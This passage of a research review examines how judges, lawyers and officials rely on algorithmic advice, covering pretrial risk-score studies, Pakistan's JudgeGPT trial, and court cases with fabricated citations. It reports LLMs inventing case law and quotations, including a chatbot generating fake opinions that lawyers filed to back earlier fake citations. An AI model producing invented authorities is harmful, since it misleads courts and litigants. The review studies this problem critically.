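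Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reproduce a report from a large mid-Atlantic city that uses its own risk-scoring instrument. The defendant scored 4 for new crime and 5 for missing court, so the report recommended release with regular in-person check-ins. In that city, only a 6 for new crime leads to a recommendation to detain. The same page listed the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering children's welfare. A pretrial officer had also recommended overriding the formula, citing a threat to others and signs of mental illness. The formula does not count homelessness or an officer's warnings, so the judge had to decide how much weight to give them.

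### How well the scores predict

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these instruments as the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who later missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who appeared, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two people who missed court had scores of 5 and 3, and three who appeared had scores of 4, 2 and 1, then five of the six possible pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and scores that ranked every pair correctly would give 1.

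A review by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS. This means that if one defendant goes on to do what the instrument predicts and another does not, the first will have the higher risk score roughly two-thirds of the time or slightly more. For sentencing instruments, studies with more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. The scores are clearly better than chance but far from reliable predictions of what a particular defendant will do.

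An AUC also measures only how well an instrument ranks people by risk. Two instruments could have the same AUC even if 20 percent of the "high risk" group reoffended under one and 60 percent under the other. A judge who wants to know what "high risk" means needs the group's reoffending rate, such as the 20 percent ProPublica reported for COMPAS and violent crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few validation studies check whether predicted chances match what happened. Most studies also count arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider missed court dates a more trustworthy measure.

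### The defendants nobody can check

It is hard to tell whether the scores or judges make fewer mistakes, because outcomes are visible only for people whom the judge released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and police rearrest 16 of them. The other 20 stay in jail, and anywhere from none to all of them might have committed crimes if released. No one can therefore tell whether the judge was right to detain them, or whether a formula that would have released ten of them would have done better.

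It is risky to assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for reasons that aren't in the score, such as a threat that the arresting officer described. Judges may also have aims other than prediction, especially at sentencing, where they consider what the offender deserves.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in courts that assign cases at random to judges who differ in leniency. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent at nearly the same rate as those with 48 percent. Simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. These estimates assume that the algorithm replaces the judge's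 decision, but courts only give the judge a score to consider.

### A trial in Dane County

Imai and colleagues ran what they call the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in criminal courts, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Each case got a number in sequence. Staff calculated PSA scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the number was even, in a printout that also included the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

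The main choice was between a signature bond, where the defendant simply promises in writing to return, and cash bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared decisions in 1,891 cases with what the PSA recommended:

| | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
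| PSA recommended cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Signature bonds in total | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70 percent of cases even when the judge had not seen it (left-hand column), because the judge and the formula were responding to similar facts. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about three cases in four. The standard error was 2.0, so the effect is probably real, but the agreement rate alone would greatly overstate it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 percent of the time, but that is the agreement rate for cases where the judge did not see it.

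Seeing the recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) moved the judge's decisions toward it. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52 percent after seeing it. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11 percent after seeing it. These two changes almost cancelled out, so the total number of signature bonds understates the effect of the advice.

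Random assignment makes it possible to test whether the decisions improved, despite the selective labels problem. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Some of these people get a signature bond, and their good behaviour is recorded. The rest get cash bail needlessly, which nobody can see. If a larger share of one group gets a signature bond and behaves well, a correspondingly smaller share of that group must be getting cash bail needlessly.

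In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crime, for example, 494 of the 943 defendants (52.4 percent) got a signature bond and committed no new crime without the PSA, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1 percent) with it, so needless cash bail was about 0.7 points rarer with the PSA. Defendants who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime made up 22.4 percent of cases without the PSA and 21.3 percent with it. Together, these differences amount to about 1.7 points fewer errors with the PSA, which could easily be due to chance. In a fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for new crime, violent crime or missed court dates.

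If the printout changed only about one decision in 18, even perfect advice could barely have reduced the overall error rate, which partly explains the null result. The raw counts are also consistent with a change of several percentage points in either direction. And because the same judge handled cases with and without the printout, the judge may have applied lessons from the PSA to cases without it, which would make its influence look smaller than it was.

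The judge had fairly good reason to override the PSA's harsher advice. By bounding the outcomes they could not observe, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that always following the PSA would have led to substantially more needless cash bail. For violent crime, the judge's own decisions were better even if needless cash bail is only 0.35 times as bad as a wrong signature bond. For missed court dates, they were better only if it is at least 1.63 times as bad. Llama 3, an older LLM that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. The researchers found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at choosing when to override it.

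These findings come from interim data from one county, covering about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues ask readers to treat them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

### Which overrides help

Angelova and colleagues studied overrides in 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 18 percent of recommendations overall, including 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain. The recommendations still influenced their decisions, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changes from release to detain.

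To evaluate the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if she had released the 85 with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who releases more people than the formula recommends, but picks them in the formula's order, does exactly as well as the formula.

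The comparison requires an estimate of how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. To make it, the researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so the outcomes for their defendants are close to what they would be if the whole group were freed. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100 percent, and repeated this for different scores.

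They estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the formula when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than picking people at random. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase. Most of the judges therefore relied on the formula too little.

Better and weaker judges overrode the formula about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the record, but they differed in how they used information that the formula lacks. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predicted more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic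 factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Letting only the good judges override the formula would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show reliably which ones are good.

These findings seem to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the PSA. The two studies cover different instruments and courts, and they also make different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which used the county's rather strict cutoff between signature bonds and cash bail. Angelova and colleagues matched the cutoff to each judge's own and tested only the ranking. A formula can rank defendants better than a judge does and still come with recommendations that would jail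 too many of them. In that case, the sensible response would be to keep the ranking and change the cutoff.

Their method also assumes that bail judges have one legitimate aim, preventing misconduct before trial. That is the only aim the law in that city allows, and the results were similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates and new crime. Still, some judges who look unskilled may have been pursuing other aims.

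### Advice as cover

A judge may follow a recommendation without believing it is right. Albright studied this in Kentucky, where judges already had access to risk predictions when a new law took effect in June 2011. The law introduced a recommendation against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. The scores were calculated as before, so any new influence had to come from the recommendation or from judges paying more attention to the scores.

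Decisions without money bail rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk defendants. Part of this increase came from judges paying more attention to the scores, which the law also required them to consider. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80 percent of cases before the law. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. She also found that these decisions rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, even though their low scores can hardly have given judges any new information.

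Albright's explanation is that when a judge follows a recommendation to release a defendant who then commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. Her results fit this explanation, but other incentives could have the same effect. According to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, and busy judges may have wanted to avoid the extra work.

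Elections provide further evidence that judges follow advice for reasons other than trust. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges' trust in the formula probably didn't rise and fall with each election, so training that corrected their beliefs about its accuracy would not address the cause of their behaviour.

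### Scores at sentencing

Judges consider more than risk when sentencing, so an accurate prediction is less decisive than it is in bail decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied Virginia, which introduced risk scores for felony sentencing and recommended alternatives to prison for some low-risk offenders. In response, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

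Judges' leniency towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, removed much of the tool's potential benefit. This leniency is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent crime, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people may be less to blame for what they do. A judge who gives a short sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may understand the score but think it irrelevant to what the defendant deserves.

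In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac report no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes another study of Virginia, covering over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny, in which Tulane researchers found more effect. It reports that a recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Lenient recommendations can affect the people who receive them with little change statewide, particularly if judges are harsher on others.

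Evidence from Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica obtained its COMPAS scores, also suggests that the scores influence judges considerably. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares sentencing before and after the county adopted COMPAS. People with low scores became much less likely to go to jail or prison than similar people had been before, and those with high scores became much more likely to. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but these results would be surprising if judges ignored the scores.

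Wisconsin's Supreme Court limited how judges may use risk scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis argued that the judge in his case had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score, partly because COMPAS's maker kept its method secret. The court upheld his sentence but held that judges may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that a score must never be the determining factor.

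It also required written warnings in any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warnings tell judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing.

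The last warning addresses the kind of overtrust that seems to have lengthened Zilly's sentence. But the ruling is hard to enforce, because a judge can write that the score only confirmed a sentence she would have imposed anyway. She may sincerely believe this, like the people in the trolley experiments who didn't notice how much ChatGPT's advice had influenced them. The warnings also list reasons to doubt the score but don't specify how much weight, if any, judges should still give it.

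### Overrides and race

A formula that excludes race can still lead to unequal treatment if judges override it more often for one group. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports that after Kentucky's 2011 law, moderate-risk Black defendants became less likely to be released than white defendants at the same risk level, a gap that was not visible before. In an earlier version of her paper, Albright (2023) found that the lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. According to her slides, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often when the defendant was Black.

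A gap like this can open even if both groups benefit. Suppose judges released 30 percent of moderate-risk defendants of either race without money bail before the law, and 50 percent of white defendants and 42 percent of Black defendants after it. There would now be a gap of eight percentage points. It could arise without any judge treating the races differently, if judges who see mostly white defendants follow the recommendation more often. Albright's finding about departures suggests that differences between judges may not fully explain the observed gap, although defendants with the same score can still differ in their charges or in what the police report says.

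In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities, but sentences for Black defendants rose relative to others' in the courts that used the tool most. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report from the same research that judges' departures from the tool's recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black offenders. The Broward County study found that confinement fell for both Black and white people after the county began using COMPAS, but the gap between them widened. The study attributes the wider gap to differences in the scores themselves, so stricter adherence to the scores would not have closed it.

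The Dane County trial showed no substantial effect on racial differences. There was some suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. In the raw counts, almost all the change among women was in one small group, non-white women. The judge set cash bail for 17 of 81 non-white women without the PSA and 6 of 73 with it, while the rate for white women stayed at about 21 percent. It would be unwise to build a theory on numbers this small.

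Removing the judge's discretion would not guarantee equal treatment either. If two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect risk score generally can't both indicate the same chance of rearrest in each group and have the same error rates in each, so someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

### Do judges overrely on scores?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance. They point to frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the tool's declining influence in Virginia. Influence also declined in Kentucky, where The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the early effect of the state's law had disappeared by 2016. In the tissue-image experiment, by contrast, people repeated more of the AI's errors as the task went on. If judges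 had gradually begun to approve the recommendations automatically, their decisions should have moved closer to those recommendations over the years.

Laboratory studies have also found that risk scores have limited influence. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues changed only 7 percent of their predictions. Green and Chen (2019) found that people who saw algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. However, these studies tested predictions rather than the decisions judges have to make. In a later experiment by Green and Chen, described in Government Technology, seeing the scores changed how participants weighed risk in their decisions. A score could therefore make a judge more cautious without misleading her about how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and tests of predictive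 accuracy would not detect this effect.

There is little sign that judges rubber-stamp risk scores, so the review's conclusion is fair in that sense. As a claim about overreliance in the strict sense, it goes further than the evidence, because none of these studies can show how often a judge gave up a right answer for a wrong score. The finding that most judges' overrides make matters worse shows that they reject a lot of good advice, but they may also accept some bad advice.

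Whether an effect is "modest" is also a matter of judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). If 40 percent of defendants would be jailed without the tool, about 30 percent would be jailed with it. They call this reduction small, and the evidence was rated weak in the meta-analysis because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. But a change of that size would matter a good deal to the people who stayed out of jail, as would Kentucky's initial jump of 50 percent.

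Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that their review is also narrow in scope. They did not search the literature systematically, and the high-quality studies cover a few instruments, overwhelmingly in the United States. Those instruments also give advice in a form that is fairly easy to resist. A judge who reads "5 out of 6" gets a number about one narrow question, often with the few facts behind it, and can weigh it against a police report and perhaps the arguments of two lawyers. The score includes no argument about the defendant. Written advice from an LLM can discuss the defendant's circumstances, cite authorities and propose a sentence with reasons, so judges' record of overriding risk scores is weak evidence that they would override LLM advice.

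## Chatbots in the hands of judges and lawyers

The first large field experiment with an LLM for judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people and almost 1.9 million cases pending in its trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the country's Federal Judicial Academy and randomly chose which of 1,559 judges from 118 district courts would get it. The trial provides good evidence of what judges ask a chatbot to do and some evidence that their courts work faster with one, but little evidence of how often judges accept wrong answers. The best-known examples of people accepting wrong answers involve lawyers and court staff who put fabricated citations into court documents.

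### The trial in Pakistan

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and has access to 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes. When a judge types a question, the system searches this collection by keyword and adds the ten best-matching passages to the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model then writes an answer with footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources. The system also gives the model a hidden instruction to cite only the cases it has received, though such instructions don't always work.

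The largest group, 1,197 judges, got JudgeGPT and a targeted course of six evening lectures. They practised using it for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. Another 180 judges got JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. According to the trial's registered plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), judges given JudgeGPT without the targeted course would still see a warning about hallucination (false or invented output). Even in the control group, 55 percent later said that they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week.

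The targeted course greatly increased use of JudgeGPT. After 40 weeks, judges who took it had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those who had the tool and the general course. Use later fell, and in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 registered users logged in. That doesn't look like growing dependence on JudgeGPT, although some judges may have moved to newer chatbots.

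### Faster courts, and perhaps better opinions

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who were in the first trained group, which started in March 2024. In the median district this share was about 20 percent. They estimate that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases in a year than it would have with no trained judges, an increase equal to 6.3 percent of the average district's total.

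The size of this effect is hard to believe. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved 38.5 more cases a month than the usual 115. But from March to August 2024, registered users averaged only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. A good template could speed up many similar cases, and the course may have helped in other ways, but a gain of a third is still large for so little use.

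The paper's summary statistics also report an average "share" of trained judges of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, which are impossible values for a share. If the analysis used those numbers, the calculation for a district with 20 percent trained judges is wrong. Pakistan's district courts closed about 50 percent more cases in 2024 than in 2023. The analysis removes any increase that was the same in every district, but large courts probably added more cases than small ones, whether or not their judges had JudgeGPT. The estimate still held up when the researchers left out one region at a time and when they compared it with results from randomly reshuffled assignments. Some increase is plausible, but the 6.3 percent estimate is unreliable.

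Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly, by less than 1 percent of the average rate for a typical difference in exposure, which is mild reassurance that the faster decisions were not worse. However, this result covers only appeals within the district courts in 2024, and it may take years to find out whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions.

The researchers also collected opinions that judges had written before and after the course, and had an LLM, GPT-5-mini, compare earlier and later opinions by the same judge without telling it which was which. It picked the later opinion as better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges who had JudgeGPT and targeted training, and 42 percent for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated 90 of the pairs agreed with the LLM's choice 71 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73 percent).

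The improvement itself is less certain. It is based on data from 259 judges and is only borderline significant. A stricter test covering both groups with access showed no clear effect (p = 0.19). The opinions came from course submissions, so they may not be typical of the judges' work.

More importantly for overtrust, an opinion can be clear and well organised but still wrong. The researchers counted references to statutes and precedents in each opinion, but a fabricated citation would raise that count as much as a real one. An appeal might expose the mistake, but only if the losing party notices it and can afford to appeal. The trial therefore does not directly measure overreliance, because that would require knowing when JudgeGPT was wrong and what the judge did next.

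### One request in five

The chat logs show delegation more directly. Mehmood and colleagues had an LLM read the judges' prompts, without JudgeGPT's replies, and choose the main intention behind each conversation. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges sought information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, they gave JudgeGPT a task for which they had already made every decision that mattered. "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order" would count, as would a request to correct grammar.

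Another fifth fell under what the researchers call "substantive AI delegation". In these conversations, the judge gave JudgeGPT the facts of a case, or a document, and left it to choose the outcome, work out the reasoning or write the opinion, with little or no analysis from the judge. One judge, for example, asked whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. The median judge delegated in this way in one conversation in eight, but at least one judge did so in every conversation.

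Judges asked for the ruling itself less often. The LLM also sorted conversations by task, and requests to decide matters such as who should win or whether to grant bail made up about 8 percent of the average judge's conversations. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a business that may have belonged to their late father and asked what should happen to the case. Much of the delegation probably consisted of requests for reasoning or a draft.

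A judge who asks JudgeGPT who should win may already have a view and want to test it, or may read the answer and reject it, so the coding doesn't show that JudgeGPT decided a fifth of these judges' cases. The coding can also miss reliance that matters. Another judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person when filing a new family suit. That is a general question about the law, but if JudgeGPT answered wrongly and the judge followed the answer, a family could lose its case over a rule that doesn't exist.

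Judges who took the targeted course asked for more help with improving and summarising text than those who had JudgeGPT with the general course. They asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. These changes are sensible because a judge can compare a summary with the document in front of her, while checking a general statement of law may take an hour of research. The targeted course also seems to have increased the share of tasks where the judge had already made the decision.

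Mehmood and colleagues plot the course's effect on the share of substantive delegation, but they give no number and don't claim that the share fell. Even a considerable fall might not have reduced the total number of such prompts. The trained judges sent at least four times as many prompts as the other group, so if the course had halved the share, they would still have sent at least twice as many prompts of this kind.

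### How a fake case gets into a court order

Asking an LLM open-ended legal questions is risky partly because citations are easy to imitate. They follow a fixed form, with the names of the parties, a volume, a page and a year, so an LLM trained on many real ones can generate a fake that fits the pattern, along with a holding that supports the user's argument. Tools that search real documents before answering have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. JudgeGPT also searches first but draws on different documents, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

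A fabricated citation can harm a case only after somebody files it, and three people have a chance to catch it. The lawyer can look up the cited case before filing, the opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look it up, and the judge should do so before relying on it. In a California dispute over a dog, none of the three caught a fabricated citation.

The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog...* describes a dispute over a couple's Labrador, Kyra, who stayed with Leslie Ann Munoz after she and Joan Pablo Torres Campos ended their domestic partnership. Torres Campos asked a San Diego family court for shared custody and visits. Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Chung Bonar, opposed this and cited two California precedents. *Marriage of Twigg* did not exist, and the citation led to an unrelated criminal case. *Marriage of Teegarden* was real, but Bonar gave the wrong year and the case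 had nothing to do with the dispute.

Bonar had found *Twigg* in a Reddit post about pet custody that a friend had sent to Munoz, who passed it on. Both women assumed the post was accurate. It isn't clear whether its author got the case from an LLM.

Torres Campos's lawyer replied without pointing out any problem with the two citations. The family court ruled against his client, and he drafted the proposed order, which cited both cases. The judge signed it, so an official ruling now cited a case that did not exist.

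On appeal, Torres Campos's lawyer finally called the precedents "invented case law". Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was valid, accused him of incompetence for failing to find it, and supplied three more citations for it, all false and none from the Reddit post. She never explained where they came from, but conceded that the fictitious citations "may have" come from her use of AI tools. The appeals court fined her $5,000 and left the family court's decision in place. It refused to award the case to Torres Campos because his side hadn't checked the citations either.

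If an LLM did produce the three later citations, Bonar may have asked a chatbot to confirm something that wasn't true. The same thing happened in *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made fabricated citations famous in 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, but ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained further false citations.

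The other two failures in the dog case had little to do with trust in AI. Torres Campos's lawyer relied on Bonar, and the judge relied on an order that neither side had challenged. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows such cases, told the Los Angeles Times that lawyers used to expect opponents to slant the record, and sometimes to lie about it, but that citing a nonexistent case was "basically unheard of". Lawyers and judges could therefore assume fairly safely that a cited case existed. LLMs have made that assumption much less safe, even for those who never use them.

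### Two rulings that judges withdrew

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued error-ridden rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. MeriTalk reported that a 20 July order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*, a 30 June decision by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities lawsuit contained quotations from cases that didn't exist. Both judges withdrew the rulings after litigants pointed out the errors.

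They explained themselves that October in letters answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "as a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the court's file. Every draft opinion in his chambers normally goes through several levels of review, including a check by citation software, but this early draft had not. The ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* quotes him as saying that it "should have never been docketed".

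Neals said that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. He said his chambers had released the draft before its usual review because of "human error". FedScoop reported that he had already verbally banned staff from using generative AI for research or drafting, and has since put the ban in writing. The intern's law school also prohibited such use.

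If these accounts are accurate, neither judge overtrusted an AI system. Neals didn't know anyone had used one, and Wingate's draft went out before its reviewers had checked it. The clerk and the intern may have believed what the tools produced, or expected someone else to correct it. Several layers of review can encourage that expectation, because each person has a reason to think the next will be more careful.

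Both judges have reputations to protect, though, and a skipped review is a convenient explanation for them. It also doesn't explain why neither judge noticed the errors before a ruling came out in his name. Grassley accepted their explanations of how the errors happened but not as an excuse. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he points out that a lawyer can't excuse a faulty brief by blaming a paralegal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors think courts have more to gain from using AI than from banning it. Neals's experience partly supports them. His ban may have encouraged the intern to hide using ChatGPT, and a reviewer who had known about it could have looked for invented quotations.

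### Counting the cases that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the database that most reports on fabricated citations rely on. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated content, usually fake citations. It had 129 cases in about May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports about 1,600 cases from 35 countries by June 2026. The latest count, which Vaquill took from the database's page, is 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Since mid-May, the database has grown by about five cases a day.

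These numbers show that the problem is common enough to burden courts, but not how often lawyers who use AI file fabricated citations. Calculating that rate would require the total number of filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and a count of the fabrications that escaped notice. A case enters the database only if somebody spots the false material, a court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin or one of his contributors finds that decision. Volokh suspects that thousands of fabrications go unnoticed, especially in state courts.

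The number of recorded cases can rise while lawyers become more careful. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 documents with AI help in one year, 2 percent of them contain a fabricated citation, and one in ten of those ends up in the database. That makes 20 cases. The next year they file 40,000 and only 1 percent contain a fabrication, but courts and opponents have started to check citations, so three in ten of those end up in the database. That makes 120 cases, six times as many, although the error rate has halved.

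Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. About two-thirds of the cases are American, but the United States has many lawsuits, and contributors may be more likely to find and report decisions in English. The database also includes people who represent themselves, so it doesn't measure how careful lawyers are.

The error rate of 17 to 33 percent that Magesh and colleagues found applies to the tools, not to the people who use them. If a tool hallucinated in 20 percent of its answers and lawyers caught 19 in 20 of those errors, only 1 percent of its answers would mislead them. To measure overreliance, researchers would need to know how many errors lawyers catch, but court records rarely show successful checks.

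### Overtrust, haste or dishonesty

A lawyer who files a fabricated citation from a chatbot has overrelied on it, but she didn't necessarily overtrust it. She may have believed the chatbot was a reliable way to look up cases, or she may have known it wasn't and filed the document unchecked because it was due in an hour.

*Mata v. Avianca* probably began with overtrust. The lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, and they seem to have treated it as a database. Lee and See's point about trusting particular functions applies here, since a system can write a good paragraph about a case and be useless for checking whether the case exists. But overtrust can't explain the bad faith that the court also found, which included "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements once others had questioned the citations.

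Ignorance is a weaker explanation for more recent cases. In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, expected the publicity around the affair to teach lawyers not to repeat it. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), a post about Charlotin's database, he conceded that this had been naive. New users keep arriving, and they may not know that chatbots fabricate citations. Other lawyers may know this but assume that their own, newer tool doesn't do it, which would still be overtrust.

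Haste probably explains many of the others. A judge who doubts a risk score may have no practical way to check it, but a lawyer with access to a legal database can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. A lawyer who skips this check either feels very sure of the answer or isn't thinking about its accuracy. Court decisions seldom reveal which, because judges mainly care whether the lawyer did her job.

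The sanctions don't show how much lawyers trusted a chatbot either, because they can depend more on how the lawyers behaved after they were caught. Volokh says that judges are still reluctant to harshly punish lawyers who admit fault, but are getting tougher on those who deny using AI or blame others. The largest penalty in the database when the Los Angeles Times reported it came from a dispute over an Oregon winery fortune, where filings contained 15 fabricated citations and eight misquotations. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke permanently dismissed the 29-million-dollar lawsuit and ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to pay more than 90,000 dollars in legal fees, on top of an earlier sanction of 15,500 dollars against one of them. He called the case "a notorious outlier" and noted that the lawyers had never adequately admitted what they did.

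An experiment like the one with the Greek teachers could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give lawyers a draft brief with a fabricated citation, tell half that a junior colleague wrote it and the other half that a chatbot did, and count how many in each group look up the case. If both groups checked equally rarely, the main problem would be how lawyers review drafts, and correcting their beliefs about AI would do little to fix it.

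## Automated advice in public administration and policy

Governments use automated advice to make decisions about individuals and, more recently, to help write policy. People who receive a benefits decision usually have no lawyer and often have to find mistakes in the calculation themselves, unlike in court, where an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up a doubtful citation. In two notorious failures, in Australia and the Netherlands, overtrust by caseworkers mattered less than decisions made higher up to do without proper review. Departments have also published policy documents that cite nonexistent research, and LLMs can overstate what real evidence shows, which is harder to notice.

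### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. Participants made a decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

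In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants did not defer more to the algorithm's predictions than to the expert's. This is good evidence that labelling advice as an algorithm's does not increase deference in a decision of this kind. It does not show that people rely on predictions sensibly, because the group advised by the algorithm and the group advised by the expert could both have given the advice too much weight. The Greek teachers also deferred mostly to the existing mark rather than to the AI label.

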